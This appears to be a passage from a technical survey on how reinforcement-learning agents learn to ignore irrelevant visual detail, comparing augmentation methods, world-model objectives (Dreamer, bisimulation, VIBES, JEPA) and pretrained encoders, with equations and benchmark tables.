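DrAC's lead over RAD is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, which is about 10. The choice of augmentation mattered much more, since choosing at random removed almost all of the gain. The automatic version of DrAC keeps a running average of the returns that followed each augmentation and usually picks the one with the highest average, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Using cropping in every game did nearly as well as using the best augmentation for each game. Much of the improvement may therefore be unrelated to ignoring scenery.

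Ko and Ok tested new backgrounds and new levels separately, and their results support this reading. With DrAC, random convolution helped on new backgrounds (1.86 times PPO's score) but hurt on new levels (0.84 times). Cropping, tested on a partly different set of games, hurt on new backgrounds (0.87 times) and helped on new levels (1.52 times).

### Augmenting after training

Augmentation that helps at test time can still interfere with learning, so Ko and Ok tried postponing it. They trained PPO without augmentation for 20 million steps, then trained the network to reproduce its own earlier action probabilities on both original and augmented versions of 500,000 frames. In Heist, applying random convolution this way raised the score on new backgrounds from 5.2 to 8.2 and left the training score almost unchanged. Using DrAC throughout training raised the score on new backgrounds only to 5.5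 and lowered the training score from 9.0 to 6.0.

Delaying augmentation until after training does not suit every game. In Chaser, cropping throughout training, in rounds separate from the PPO updates, raised the training score from 5.6 to 6.5, while cropping only after training lowered it to 4.8. Stopping early doesn't work well either. When Ko and Ok used cropping only for the first 5 million steps of Chaser, the agent's responses to original and cropped frames diverged again. They note that in image classification, by contrast, a short period of augmentation is enough.

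### Choosing which parts of the image to alter

The augmentations so far treat the whole image alike or pick places at random. Saliency-guided Q-networks instead use the gradients of the agent's value estimates to learn a mask of the pixels that matter. *DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the results are sensitive to the setting for how many pixels to hide, which is often 95 to 98 per cent. Local feature swapping, a method from 2022, randomly exchanges neighbouring positions in the output of an encoder layer during training, which discourages the policy from relying on exact locations.

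DeGuV uses a depth camera to decide what to keep. A small convolutional network M turns the depth image into a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the agent sees the colour image multiplied by this mask:

$$o_{\text{masked}} = o_{\text{colour}} \odot M(o_{\text{depth}})$$

Recolouring a table does not change its distance from the camera, so the mask stays the same when the algorithm augments the colours. The mask network learns from the same loss as the value estimate. DeGuV also uses SVEA's loss and a second objective that brings the encoder's outputs for original and altered frames closer together.

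Pham and colleagues tested it on four simulated robot-arm tasks from RL-ViGen. The first column below averages the return over the training scene and three levels of visual change. The second gives the share of the training return that agents kept in the changed scenes.

| Method | Average return | Training return kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 148 | 41 |
| Saliency-guided Q-network | 168 | 50 |
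| SVEA | 196 | 43 |
| DeGuV | 311 | 83 |

In the cube-lifting task, DeGuV's mask kept only 16 per cent of the image. DeGuV's return in the hardest scenes was 227, compared with 24 for the saliency-guided network and 12 for SVEA. However, DeGuV used depth images and the other methods did not, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra sensor. The tests also used only three random seeds. SVEA kept barely more of its training return than DrQ-v2 did, which is a much weaker result than its earlier tests on control tasks would suggest.

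Neither type of mask is designed to detect shortcuts. A saliency mask marks the pixels that already affect the value estimate, including those of a timer if the agent relies on one. Training a mask on the value loss similarly favors keeping any cue that predicts reward during training.

### Agents that plan with a learned model

Augmentation is harder to use in agents that plan with a world model. The encoder turns the current frame into a vector. The model predicts the next vector from that one, then each later vector from its previous prediction. If an unfamiliar background distorts the first vector, the error can grow at every step.

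VIGOR, the method of Park and colleagues, applies small shifts to half of each training batch, and both shifts and random overlay to the other half. Starting from these vectors, the model predicts several steps ahead, and training pulls each prediction towards the encoder's output for the real later frame, which has received only a small shift. For the first step, the loss is

$$L = \big\|\,d(z_t, a_t) - z^{\text{weak}}_{t+1}\,\big\|^2$$

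where d is the world model, z_t the vector for the current frame, and z^weak the target vector. As in SVEA, the strong augmentation stays out of the target. A second loss brings together the encoder's outputs for the weakly and strongly altered versions of the same frame.

The table gives average returns on six control tasks and four robot-arm tasks in visually changed scenes. Spectrum random masking, the best of the earlier methods, removes random parts of an image's frequency spectrum.

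| Agent | Control tasks | Robot-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| Spectrum random masking | 752 | 92 |
| TD-MPC2 (with a world model) | 599 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| DreamerV3 (with a world model) | 635 | 64 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |

VIGOR's advantage on the robot-arm tasks is smaller when measured by the interquartile mean, at 58.7 versus 50.5 for spectrum random masking. On the control tasks, it learned about as quickly as TD-MPC2 without augmentation.

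To test the design, Park and colleagues applied strong augmentation to the whole batch. On two control tasks, this reduced the score in changed scenes to 48 per cent of VIGOR's, compared with 83 per cent with small shifts alone. Removing the loss on the model's predictions had its largest effect on two robot-arm tasks, where the score fell to 46 per cent.

VIGOR still performed well on three control tasks when random convolution or spectrum masking replaced overlay, and Park and colleagues conclude that its robustness does not depend on the choice of augmentation. This holds only for changes of appearance, since new camera rotations, which none of the augmentations simulate, remained difficult.

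### When the designer chooses the wrong invariance

Using an augmentation means assuming that something in the image is irrelevant, and a wrong assumption can remove information the agent needs. Ko and Ok did not use random colour changes in games where an object's colour has meaning. They also avoided cropping in games whose view follows the character, because cropping could make the character hard to find. Mirroring can also be wrong because, as Raileanu and colleagues point out, flipping the frame reverses the rewards for moving left and right.

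Ko and Ok tested a clearly wrong augmentation by using a black image and training the agent to respond to it as it would to the real frame. In Chaser, DrAC with this augmentation had a training score of 1.5, compared with 5.6 for PPO. Their automatic selector, which could also choose no augmentation, avoided this loss in performance.

A wrong augmentation can also strengthen a shortcut. Suppose that in the one-number example it reverses the sign of the real signal at random and leaves the irrelevant copy alone. The error is then

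$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[k_1^2 + (k_2-1)^2\big]$$

and training leads to (0, 1), which relies entirely on the wrong input. Something similar could happen in a game where red marks dangerous objects, if those objects usually stand on the left in the training levels. Randomizing the colours would encourage the agent to judge danger by position.

Selecting augmentations automatically does little to prevent an agent from learning shortcuts. Raileanu and colleagues and Ko and Ok both select augmentations by the agent's return in training, where a shortcut works as well as the intended rule. An augmentation that removes the shortcut may therefore score no higher than one that leaves it in place, and may score lower if it slows learning.

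Some cues survive all the usual augmentations. The clock in a Sonic level shows the same readable time after the level is recoloured or the image is shifted by four pixels. In Pong, a shift moves the ball and the opponent's paddle together, so the paddle still reveals the ball's height. Random patches sometimes cover the paddle, but they sometimes cover the ball too. Redrawing the paddle at a random height in the recorded frames, while requiring the same action, would break the link between the paddle's height and the ball's, but this works only if someone already suspects that the agent relies on the paddle.

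## World models that reconstruct pixels

Augmentation alters the frames an agent learns from. If the agent has a world model, researchers can also change what that model is trained to predict. Many world models learn by reconstructing each frame from a compressed representation, so they tend to keep any information that helps reconstruct the frame, whether or not the agent needs it.

### How a Dreamer agent learns

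The best-known example is Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Dream to Control*. Dreamer first trains its world model on recorded play. An encoder combines each 64-by-64-pixel frame with the previous latent state and action to produce a new latent state, a short vector that describes the current situation. A transition model predicts this latent state without using the frame. A decoder reconstructs the frame from the latent state, and a reward model predicts the reward.

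The policy and the value function then train on imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from the latent state of a recorded frame and runs for 15 steps. At each step, the policy chooses an action, the transition model predicts the next latent state, and the reward model predicts the reward. This stage uses no images, so the decoder serves only to train the rest of the world model. The agent then plays another episode, adds it to the recordings and repeats the process.

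The world model minimizes

$$L = \sum_t \Big[-\ln q(o_t\mid s_t) \;-\; \ln q(r_t\mid s_t) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,\|\,q(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

where s_t is the latent state, o_t the frame, a_t the action and r_t the reward. The first term is the error in the redrawn frame and the second is the error in the predicted reward. The third measures how much the latent state computed from the frame differs from the one predicted without it, which encourages latent states that are easy to predict.

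Dreamer's performance depends heavily on its decoder. In the 2019 experiments on 20 control tasks, reconstruction worked best on most tasks, a contrastive objective solved about half of them, and predicting reward alone was not enough. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested the third version, DreamerV3, on 14 tasks by blocking either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent states. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. Using reconstruction and a single set of settings, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks.

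### Why the loss favours large areas

The reconstruction error is a sum over pixels, so an object's weight in the loss depends on its size and contrast, not on its importance to the task. In a 64×64 frame, a 2×2 ball fills 4 of the 4,096 pixels. If leaving it out adds 1 unit of error at each of those pixels, the total error rises by 4 units. Lowering the error by 0.001 on each of the other 4,092 pixels reduces the total by 4.092 units. A model that can't do both gets a lower loss by drawing the background slightly better and leaving out the ball.

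The reward term does little to correct this, because it covers only one number per frame. If the model uses a Gaussian with variance 1 for both pixels and reward, each error e adds ½e² to the loss. Predicting a reward of 0 when the true reward is 1 then adds ½. An error of 1/64 (about 1.6 per cent of the range from black to white) on each of 4,096 greyscale pixels adds the same amount.

The third term doesn't remove predictable backgrounds either. Suppose one of eight videos plays behind a robot. Identifying the video adds at most ln 8 (about 2.1) to the third term, and only once if the video then continues predictably. If knowing the video lowers the squared error by 0.01 per pixel, the first term falls by about 20 on every frame.

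A background that never changes is much less of a problem, because the decoder can store it in its weights and the latent state doesn't need to describe it. This helps explain why Dreamer can do well on standard control tasks, where the scenery stays the same, but badly when a video plays behind the robot.

In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of limited capacity. They trained Dreamer to make a two-legged "cheetah" run, using world models of half, normal and double size. Size made little difference when the background was plain. All three models did much worse with a complex background, but performance rose with size. The task needed the same information in both cases, so the background must have taken up capacity that the smaller models needed for the task.

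Small objects are the most likely to be lost, as expected from how few pixels they cover. *Dreaming* (2020) describes "object vanishing", in which Dreamer's reconstructions lose small objects or thin poles. A version without a decoder did better on tasks with such objects, but about the same when the important objects were large. In the running task, however, removing the decoder made the latent states lose the checkered floor pattern that shows how fast the robot is moving.

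*StarWM* tested whether simple classifiers could recover an object's colour, shape and size from DreamerV3's latent states. When the object stayed in one place on an empty background, they did so with 100 per cent accuracy, even after the model had predicted 15 steps without new frames. Accuracy fell gradually as visual distractions became more complex.

Unpredictable images can also trap curiosity-driven agents. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) added a random visual distractor that responded to the agent's actions. In three grid-world tasks, success rates fell to near zero for exploration methods that did not compare several models' predictions.

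### Splitting the latent state

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps the decoder but gives the background somewhere else to go. It trains two world models side by side. The task model produces a latent state s⁺ and predicts reward from it. The distractor model produces s⁻, from which a separate network also tries to predict reward, but the distractor model trains to make that network fail. Each model draws an image, and a learned mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, combines them:

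$$\hat{o} = \hat{o}^{+} \odot M + \hat{o}^{-} \odot (1 - M)$$

The policy uses only s⁺. If the method works, the distractor model draws the video and the task model draws the robot.

This division fails if the distractor model reconstructs everything, including the robot, or if it reconstructs nothing, which turns TIA back into ordinary Dreamer. To prevent the second failure, TIA also trains the distractor model to reconstruct the whole frame on its own. The balance between this reconstruction term and the reward penalty needed separate tuning for different control tasks. The penalty also works poorly early in training, when a random policy earns few rewards, and Fu and colleagues expect TIA to do worse when rewards are very sparse.

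TIA outperformed Dreamer on control tasks with driving videos in the background. In the Atari games *Demon Attack*, *Robotank* and *Yars' Revenge*, it matched or beat two Q-learning agents after half as much play. Agents trained with one set of background videos could handle new ones, but agents trained with random noise did worse when the background was changed to video.

TIA separates features by whether they correlate with reward, so it is unsuited to removing a spurious cue. On the training levels of Sonic, the timer helps predict reward, so the penalty pushes it out of the distractor model and leaves the task model to represent it.

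Denoised MDPs, a method from 2022, instead sorts information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects reward. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), the method treats information as useful only if it meets both conditions. This rule would discard the Sonic timer, which runs whatever the agent does. It could also discard something the agent needs but can't control, such as the position of a target. The paper also reports that the method's results with distractions were moderate and varied more between runs.

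A more recent method, *TaskSense* (2026), also keeps reconstruction but identifies the task-relevant parts of the frame before the encoder compresses it.

### Grouping states by reward and future

Bisimulation defines relevance without reference to pixels. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same distribution over groups of bisimilar states. Two frames that show a robot in the same pose and motion against different background videos belong in the same group.

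Exact groups are too strict for continuous tasks, where tiny differences in reward would separate almost every state. A bisimulation metric measures the difference instead:

$$d(s_i,s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big| + c\,W\big(P(\cdot\mid s_i,a),P(\cdot\mid s_j,a)\big)\Big]$$

R is the reward, P is the distribution of next states, and c is a weight between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d to measure distances between next states, so the definition of d is recursive.

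Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) used this idea to train an encoder in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), takes pairs of recorded frames and minimizes

$$\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1 - |r_i-r_j| - \gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

where z is the encoder's output and P̂ is a learned model of the next one. If two frames have rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, and their predicted next vectors are a distance of 2 apart, the target distance with γ = 0.99 is 0.3 + 1.98 = 2.28. If the rewards and predictions are identical, the target is zero, however different the frames look.

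A method that reconstructs images generally did best on control tasks with plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the alternatives when the background contained videos. An encoder trained with moving circles behind the robot also worked with videos that were not in its training data. In simulated highway driving, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic and 107 for DeepMDP, an earlier method that also predicts latent states and rewards. However, DeepMDP had less intense crashes.

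These results have not held up well on a harder test. Freed and colleagues ran DBC on the Distracting Control Suite, which also changes the camera and colours, and it averaged 68 points out of 1,000.

DBC can also lose information when rewards are sparse. If every recorded reward is zero, an encoder that gives all frames the same vector has zero bisimulation loss, because all distances and differences are zero. DBC also trains its encoder through the value estimate, but that provides little information without rewards. Even with frequent rewards, the encoder keeps only what one task requires. Zhang and colleagues successfully reused an encoder trained for walking to learn standing and running, but note that it would not transfer to picking up objects, which have no effect on the reward for walking.

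Their theory bounds the error in the optimal value when the agent treats states within ε of each other as identical:

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}$$

With γ and c both at 0.99, this is 20,000ε, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is tiny.

Bisimulation can even require an encoder to keep a misleading cue. Take the two corridors from the discussion of value functions, where the goal is 5 steps ahead behind green wallpaper and 20 steps ahead behind blue. Walking forward is right in both, but the future rewards differ. Under the unweighted form of the distance that DBC uses, and a policy that always walks forward, the two starting frames should be

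$$0.99^5 + 0.99^{20} \approx 1.77$$

apart, although their values differ by only 0.133. The encoder can produce that distance only by representing the wallpaper. Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that the stacked frames show the full state, which is not the case when the goal is out of sight.

### Contrastive and prototype targets

Contrastive training replaces drawing the frame with recognizing it. In the 2019 version of Dreamer, the contrastive objective maximizes

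$$\ln q(s_t\mid o_t) - \ln \sum_{o'} q(s_t\mid o')$$

where o′ runs over the frames in the training batch. The latent state must fit its own frame better than it fits the others. If every frame had the same latent state, the model could not tell them apart, so the second term prevents that outcome.

A contrastive objective removes the direct link between an object's area and its weight in the loss, but it doesn't identify what is relevant. For example, a distinctive building in a background video may be the easiest way to recognize a frame. Contrastive training and reconstruction both did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' driving test.

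Later versions changed what the latent state has to match. DreamerPro (2022) combines prediction over time with prototypes, which are learned reference points for clusters of similar images. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) trains latent states and actions to predict features of small patches in future frames. The method matched Dreamer on plain backgrounds and substantially outperformed it with distractors or videos, so the weak 2019 results don't apply to every contrastive objective.

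Earlier alternatives to reconstruction did worse than Dreamer in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent must gather resources and make tools. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) matched Dreamer there with a model that predicts its own next latent vector. This shows that such a model can learn a visually varied game without a decoder, but Crafter does not test whether the model ignores distractors.

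### Predicting only reward and value

MuZero, a planning agent for board games and Atari, learns a model of rewards and values for a specific task without reconstructing the screen's pixels. The TD-MPC family takes a similar approach to continuous control, and TD-MPC2 also predicts the next latent state.

A model of this kind is not trained to encode a random video, but it may not receive enough information to learn the task. If an agent earns a reward of 1 once every 1,000 steps, always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of only 0.001. Predicting value spreads information about that reward over earlier steps, but the training targets depend on the agent's own estimates, which can make training unstable. Hafner and colleagues note that MuZero needed large amounts of experience.

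Reward can also be easier to predict than the right action. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that earns reward for moving forward. The position of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next movement may require the position of every limb.

Removing the decoder also does not teach the encoder to handle new images. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) notes that TD-MPC2 does not have to reconstruct visual corruption but still has to encode the corrupted pixels. Park and colleagues trained agents on clean images, where they did not need to ignore a changing background, and tested them in visually changed scenes. TD-MPC2 without augmentation scored slightly lower than DreamerV3 in those scenes.

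### Variational bisimulation and current Dreamer scores

The method of Freed and colleagues, called VIBES, replaces Dreamer's reconstruction term with a test of whether the latent state has lost anything that matters for later predictions. It maximizes

$$\sum_t \left[\ln \frac{\hat p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{\hat p_{\text{adv}}(s_t\mid \text{full history})} + \ln \hat p(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

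The numerator comes from a model that is given only the previous latent state and action, and the denominator from a second network, the adversary, that is given all the earlier frames, latent states and actions. If the adversary predicts better, the previous latent state is missing useful information. The last term requires the latent state to predict reward.

A latent state that kept everything would also satisfy this objective. The pressure to discard distractors comes from a separate limit on how much information the encoder can pass on, because its output is a fixed-length vector to which it always adds a small amount of noise.

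The table gives average returns after 500,000 steps on the Distracting Control Suite, with background videos that the agents had not seen in training. The first column covers six tasks, and the other columns show three of those tasks. HRSSM is a bisimulation-based method from 2024.

| Method | Average | Reaching a target | Cheetah running | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 62 | 29 |
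| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 309 | 547 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 454 | 611 |
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 489 | 574 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 436 | 556 |
| VIBES network with reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 469 | 639 |

The last row shows that reconstruction explains only part of the 424-point gap between DreamerV3 and VIBES. With a reconstruction loss, the VIBES network averaged 140 points more than DreamerV3. Replacing that loss with prediction of rewards and latent states added 189 points, and the adversary added 95. Reconstruction was competitive in the running task and did better in the walking task, which Freed and colleagues could not explain.

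Of the three tasks shown, VIBES improved most over DreamerV3 on reaching a target. The target is small and appears in a random place, and the agent cannot move it. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods focus on the parts of the scene that the agent controls, while VIBES has to represent the target to predict the reward.

DreamerV3's score of 277 comes from a version with about 12 million parameters, the smallest of the six sizes in Hafner and colleagues' scaling experiment, which went up to 400 million. Larger models might do better under distractors, as they did in Fu and colleagues' test. The comparison excluded the newer Dreamer 4 because it addresses a different problem, learning many tasks from recorded human demonstrations.

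DreamerV3 does much better when the background is complex but static. In Realistic ManiSkill, a simulated robot arm works in front of one of 88 real indoor scenes, which stays the same throughout an episode. The results for TIA, Denoised MDPs and HRSSM come from the 2024 HRSSM paper.

| Method | Learned parameters (millions) | Lifting a cube | Turning a tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA | 13.8 | 274 | 47 |
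| Denoised MDPs | 7.5 | 155 | 71 |
| HRSSM | 11.0 | 284 | 278 |
| DreamerV3, small | 0.7 | 435 | 105 |
| DreamerV3 | 10.5 | 607 | 851 |
| VIBES | 3.3 | 562 | 757 |

The differences between VIBES and the larger DreamerV3 are not statistically significant, but their latent states are very different. For each frame in the cube task, Freed and colleagues found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar latent states. With DreamerV3, 41 per cent of these showed the same room, compared with 8 per cent for VIBES. An encoder that ignored the room would give about 1 per cent. DreamerV3 therefore represented the room in detail and still learned to lift the cube, so finding background information in a latent state does not prove that the policy depends on it.

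VIBES loses some of reconstruction's generality because its latent states suit a single reward, so the agent has to relearn them if the task changes. Sparse rewards may also be a problem, because a constant latent state would perfectly satisfy the adversary's part of the objective, and only the reward term prevents this.

The proof that the best possible encoder groups states by bisimulation also assumes training data that cover all histories and actions. If a clock always shows 12 at the pit, the data contain no example of the pit at another time. The objective then does not determine whether the latent state records the pit or the clock.

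### Controllability in JEPA world models

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the encoder's next output instead of the next image. Its basic loss is

$$\big\|\,\mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}) - \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{enc}(o_t),a_t)\,\big\|^2$$

If the encoder gives every frame the same vector and the predictor always outputs that vector, the loss is zero but the model has learned nothing. This is called representation collapse. Training the model with a decoder prevents this, because the decoder cannot reconstruct different frames from identical vectors.

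JEPA models need another safeguard. LeWM, a JEPA model from 2026, uses a penalty that spreads the vectors out in all directions. SMWM, another 2026 model, instead requires a small network to work out the agent's action from two successive vectors, which is impossible if the vectors never change.

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) combined both safeguards and split the vector in two. The action must be predictable from the controllable part, which has 128 numbers. Training penalizes the uncontrollable part, which has 64 numbers, for containing information about the action. Each part has its own predictor, but only the controllable part's receives the action. The agent learns from recordings without rewards, then plans by searching for actions that bring the predicted controllable part close to that of a goal image.

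The distractors were coloured rectangles that moved along the edges of the frame without covering the task. Every model tested with distractors was also trained with rectangles of this kind. The table gives success rates, and those for LeWM and SMWM without distractors come from their original papers.

| Task | Rectangles | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a thin arm | 0 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
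| Reaching with a thin arm | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 64 | – | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Moving between two rooms | 0 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Moving between two rooms | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Moving between two rooms | 32 | – | 0.46 | 0.82 |

LeWM had no decoder, yet two rectangles ruined its performance in two tasks, so removing reconstruction is not enough to make a world model robust. With two rectangles, SMWM did as well as CF-JEPA except in the reaching task, where the arm covers few pixels. CF-JEPA's advantage was clearer with many rectangles.

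Byrd and colleagues confirmed the collapse in the reaching task by measuring how the vectors' variation was spread across directions. The measure is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and rises as the variation spreads over more. Two rectangles reduced the measure from 48.2 to 2.2 for LeWM, from 3.7 to 1.0 for SMWM, and from 42.3 to 12.9 for CF-JEPA. A decoder trained afterwards could redraw the arm from CF-JEPA's controllable part but not from the other two models' vectors.

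The split hurts performance in clean scenes, where CF-JEPA trailed LeWM by 0.25 in the reaching task and 0.18 in the pushing task. CF-JEPA did better at pushing with two rectangles than with none, possibly because the spreading penalty forces the model to fill the uncontrollable part. Without distractors to put there, it may store information about the block instead. The model trained with rectangles also scored 0.87 when the researchers removed them.

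In one task, robust scores had little to do with vision. A robot arm had to move a cube, and both SMWM and CF-JEPA still succeeded about 70 per cent of the time with 128 rectangles. Success did not change even when the researchers hid the whole scene, because the actions specified where the robot's hand should go and the agent needed only the goal image, not its current view. In another task, the agent controlled the joints directly and had to see the arm. With 16 rectangles and a tolerance of 3 centimetres, CF-JEPA succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for SMWM and 36 per cent for LeWM.

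The method assumes that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part, which would be wrong if a person were working beside the robot. Controllability also does not separate useful features from spurious ones. In a side-scrolling game, the timer runs by itself, so it belongs in the uncontrollable part. But pressing "right" scrolls the background, so the scenery helps reveal the agent's action and belongs in the controllable part, where the planner can use it.

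## Pretrained visual encoders

Most of the agents described so far trained their visual encoders while learning their task, often from a handful of scenes. A policy can instead use an encoder pretrained on a large collection of images or video. Such collections show similar objects in many rooms and lighting conditions, so researchers hoped that policies using these encoders would ignore clutter. Some do, but the benefit depends on how the encoder was trained and on what changes in the scene.

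### The recipe and the main encoders

Researchers first train an encoder φ on images that have nothing to do with the robot's task. They then either freeze it, which means keeping its weights fixed, or fine-tune it, which means continuing to adjust them on the task. A small policy network turns the encoder's output into an action:

$$a = \pi(\phi(o))$$

The policy can learn from reward or by imitating recorded demonstrations.

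The table lists five common encoders. The dataset sizes come from *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) and *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025).

| Encoder | Training data | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | 3,500 hours of first-person video | Give nearby frames similar outputs and match video to descriptions |
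| MVP | 700,000 frames of people handling objects | Fill in hidden patches |
| VC-1 | First-person video and ordinary photographs | Fill in hidden patches |
| CLIP | 400 million captioned images | Match images to captions |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, no labels | Mainly, give altered copies of an image similar outputs |

### Competition from a small network

Earlier papers reported that frozen encoders beat networks trained from scratch, but those networks were often trained without augmentation. Hansen and colleagues trained a network of four to six convolutional layers with random-shift augmentation and compared it with R3M, MVP and PVR (an encoder trained on ImageNet photographs) across 17 tasks. The table gives success rates for some of the imitation-learned policies. The last column uses the best frozen encoder for each task, which favours pretraining.

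| Task | From scratch | From scratch, with shifts | Best frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turns a pen | 22.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Robot hand moves a ball | 16.9 | 51.4 | 47.5 |
| Real arm reaches | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Real arm picks up an object | 25 | 55 | 35 |

These tests kept the scene the same. When the researchers changed the scenery in simulated control tasks, the small network did better than the frozen encoders if it was trained with strong augmentation. With random colours, it scored 53.1 out of 100 after training with colour jitter, compared with 37.2 for the best frozen encoder. With video backgrounds, it scored 46.6 after training with random overlay, compared with 9.2 for the best frozen encoder.

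R3M and MVP, whose pretraining did not vary colours, were no more robust than the small network trained with shifts alone. PVR, which was pretrained with colour jitter, was more robust, but it also differed from the others in its data and objective. Adding jitter only while training the policy, with the encoder frozen, did not help.

Fine-tuning helped only with augmentation, and not for every encoder. On the robot-hand tasks, fine-tuning R3M with random-shift augmentation raised its success rate from 64.0 to 80.5 per cent, while fine-tuning without it lowered the rate to 55.5. MVP got worse with or without augmentation. Hansen and colleagues attribute much of the frozen encoders' weakness to the difference between real photographs and simulated scenes, and expect pretraining to help more in visually complex tasks.

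### Attention that separates objects

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, looked for properties that make an encoder robust. They froze 15 encoders and trained a small network on each to imitate demonstrations of ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave. They then tested the networks, without further training, in scenes with different lighting or textures, or with up to nine extra objects.

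Encoders designed for robot manipulation had no advantage under these changes. Two of them, R3M and VIP, beat standard encoders in the training scenes, but the best of the four manipulation encoders ranked only seventh overall. The success rate of one version of MVP fell from 39.9 to 6.6 per cent.

Many of the encoders were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. For these, the best predictor of robustness was how closely the attention in the last block followed the outlines of objects. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index:

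$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

where A is the area that the attention map marks and B is the area of the object. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 60, J is 60/140, or about 0.43. Accuracy on ImageNet and a preference for shape over texture predicted robustness poorly for vision transformers. Those with the highest Jaccard index also kept the highest success rates as the number of extra objects grew.

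A real robot using MoCo-v3, which has a high segmentation score, picked up a screwdriver in four of ten attempts, but it never did so using MVP. The test changed both the lighting and the screwdriver's position, so it does not isolate robustness to appearance.

An encoder can separate objects from the background without identifying which objects matter to the task. One that segmented Pong perfectly would outline the opponent's paddle as clearly as the ball.

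### Frozen vision in world models

Pretrained encoders at first seemed to offer little benefit to agents with world models. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug et al., 2024) tested frozen encoders, including CLIP, R3M, DINOv2 and VC-1, in DreamerV3 and a smaller selection in TD-MPC2. The agents learned from reward on ten tasks. They trained on 80 per cent of the variations in features such as colour, size and object position, and were tested on the rest.

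Encoders trained from scratch learned at least as quickly as pretrained ones in most cases and performed best on average on the unseen variations. The most likely explanation is that ordinary visual pretraining does not use reward. In a pendulum task, agents with larger errors in predicted reward tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicting the next latent state were only weakly related to performance (−0.22).

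The training variations may have made this test too easy for the encoders trained from scratch, because their training had already included many colours. Jones and colleagues reproduced the result in a similar test with DreamerV3, then tested changes of a kind absent from training. When the wood of a table became darker, the agent with the encoder trained from scratch did worse than random play. An agent whose DINOv2 encoder was fine-tuned only in the last quarter of its layers lost 28 per cent of its return. In simulated driving with severe fog, rain or darkness, the from-scratch agent lost 87 per cent of its return and the agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 33 per cent.

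Fine-tuning the whole encoder removed much of this protection. On the new table, fully fine-tuned agents turned their camera away and failed. One agent's attention maps had spread over the table, and Jones and colleagues suspect it had learned to use the wood's texture as a cue. The fully fine-tuned encoders had also lost most of their ability to classify ordinary photographs.

These results are more favourable to pretraining than those of Hansen and colleagues, but the comparison did not include a from-scratch encoder with strong augmentation. Each result also comes from only three training runs. The realistic scenes may have suited encoders trained on photographs better than the simple control tasks did.

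### Why freezing does not remove a shortcut

A frozen encoder keeps the features that its pretraining required. MVP, for example, is trained to fill in hidden image patches, so it has to represent the background, much as a world model does when it reconstructs pixels. The small policy trained on top of the encoder learns from demonstrations or reward, and it can use any of these features that predict the right action.

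In the one-number example, stronger irrelevant inputs received more weight, and here the encoder sets that strength. If it represents the background c times as strongly as the real signal, the background's share of the action on the training level is

$$\frac{c^2}{1+c^2}$$

This share is about 1 per cent if c is 0.1 and 90 per cent if c is 3. An encoder that represents objects strongly and scenery weakly therefore makes a background shortcut less likely but does not rule it out. Freezing the encoder keeps c constant, whereas fine-tuning can increase it when the background helps predict reward. Such an increase would fit the failure of the fully fine-tuned agents on the new table.

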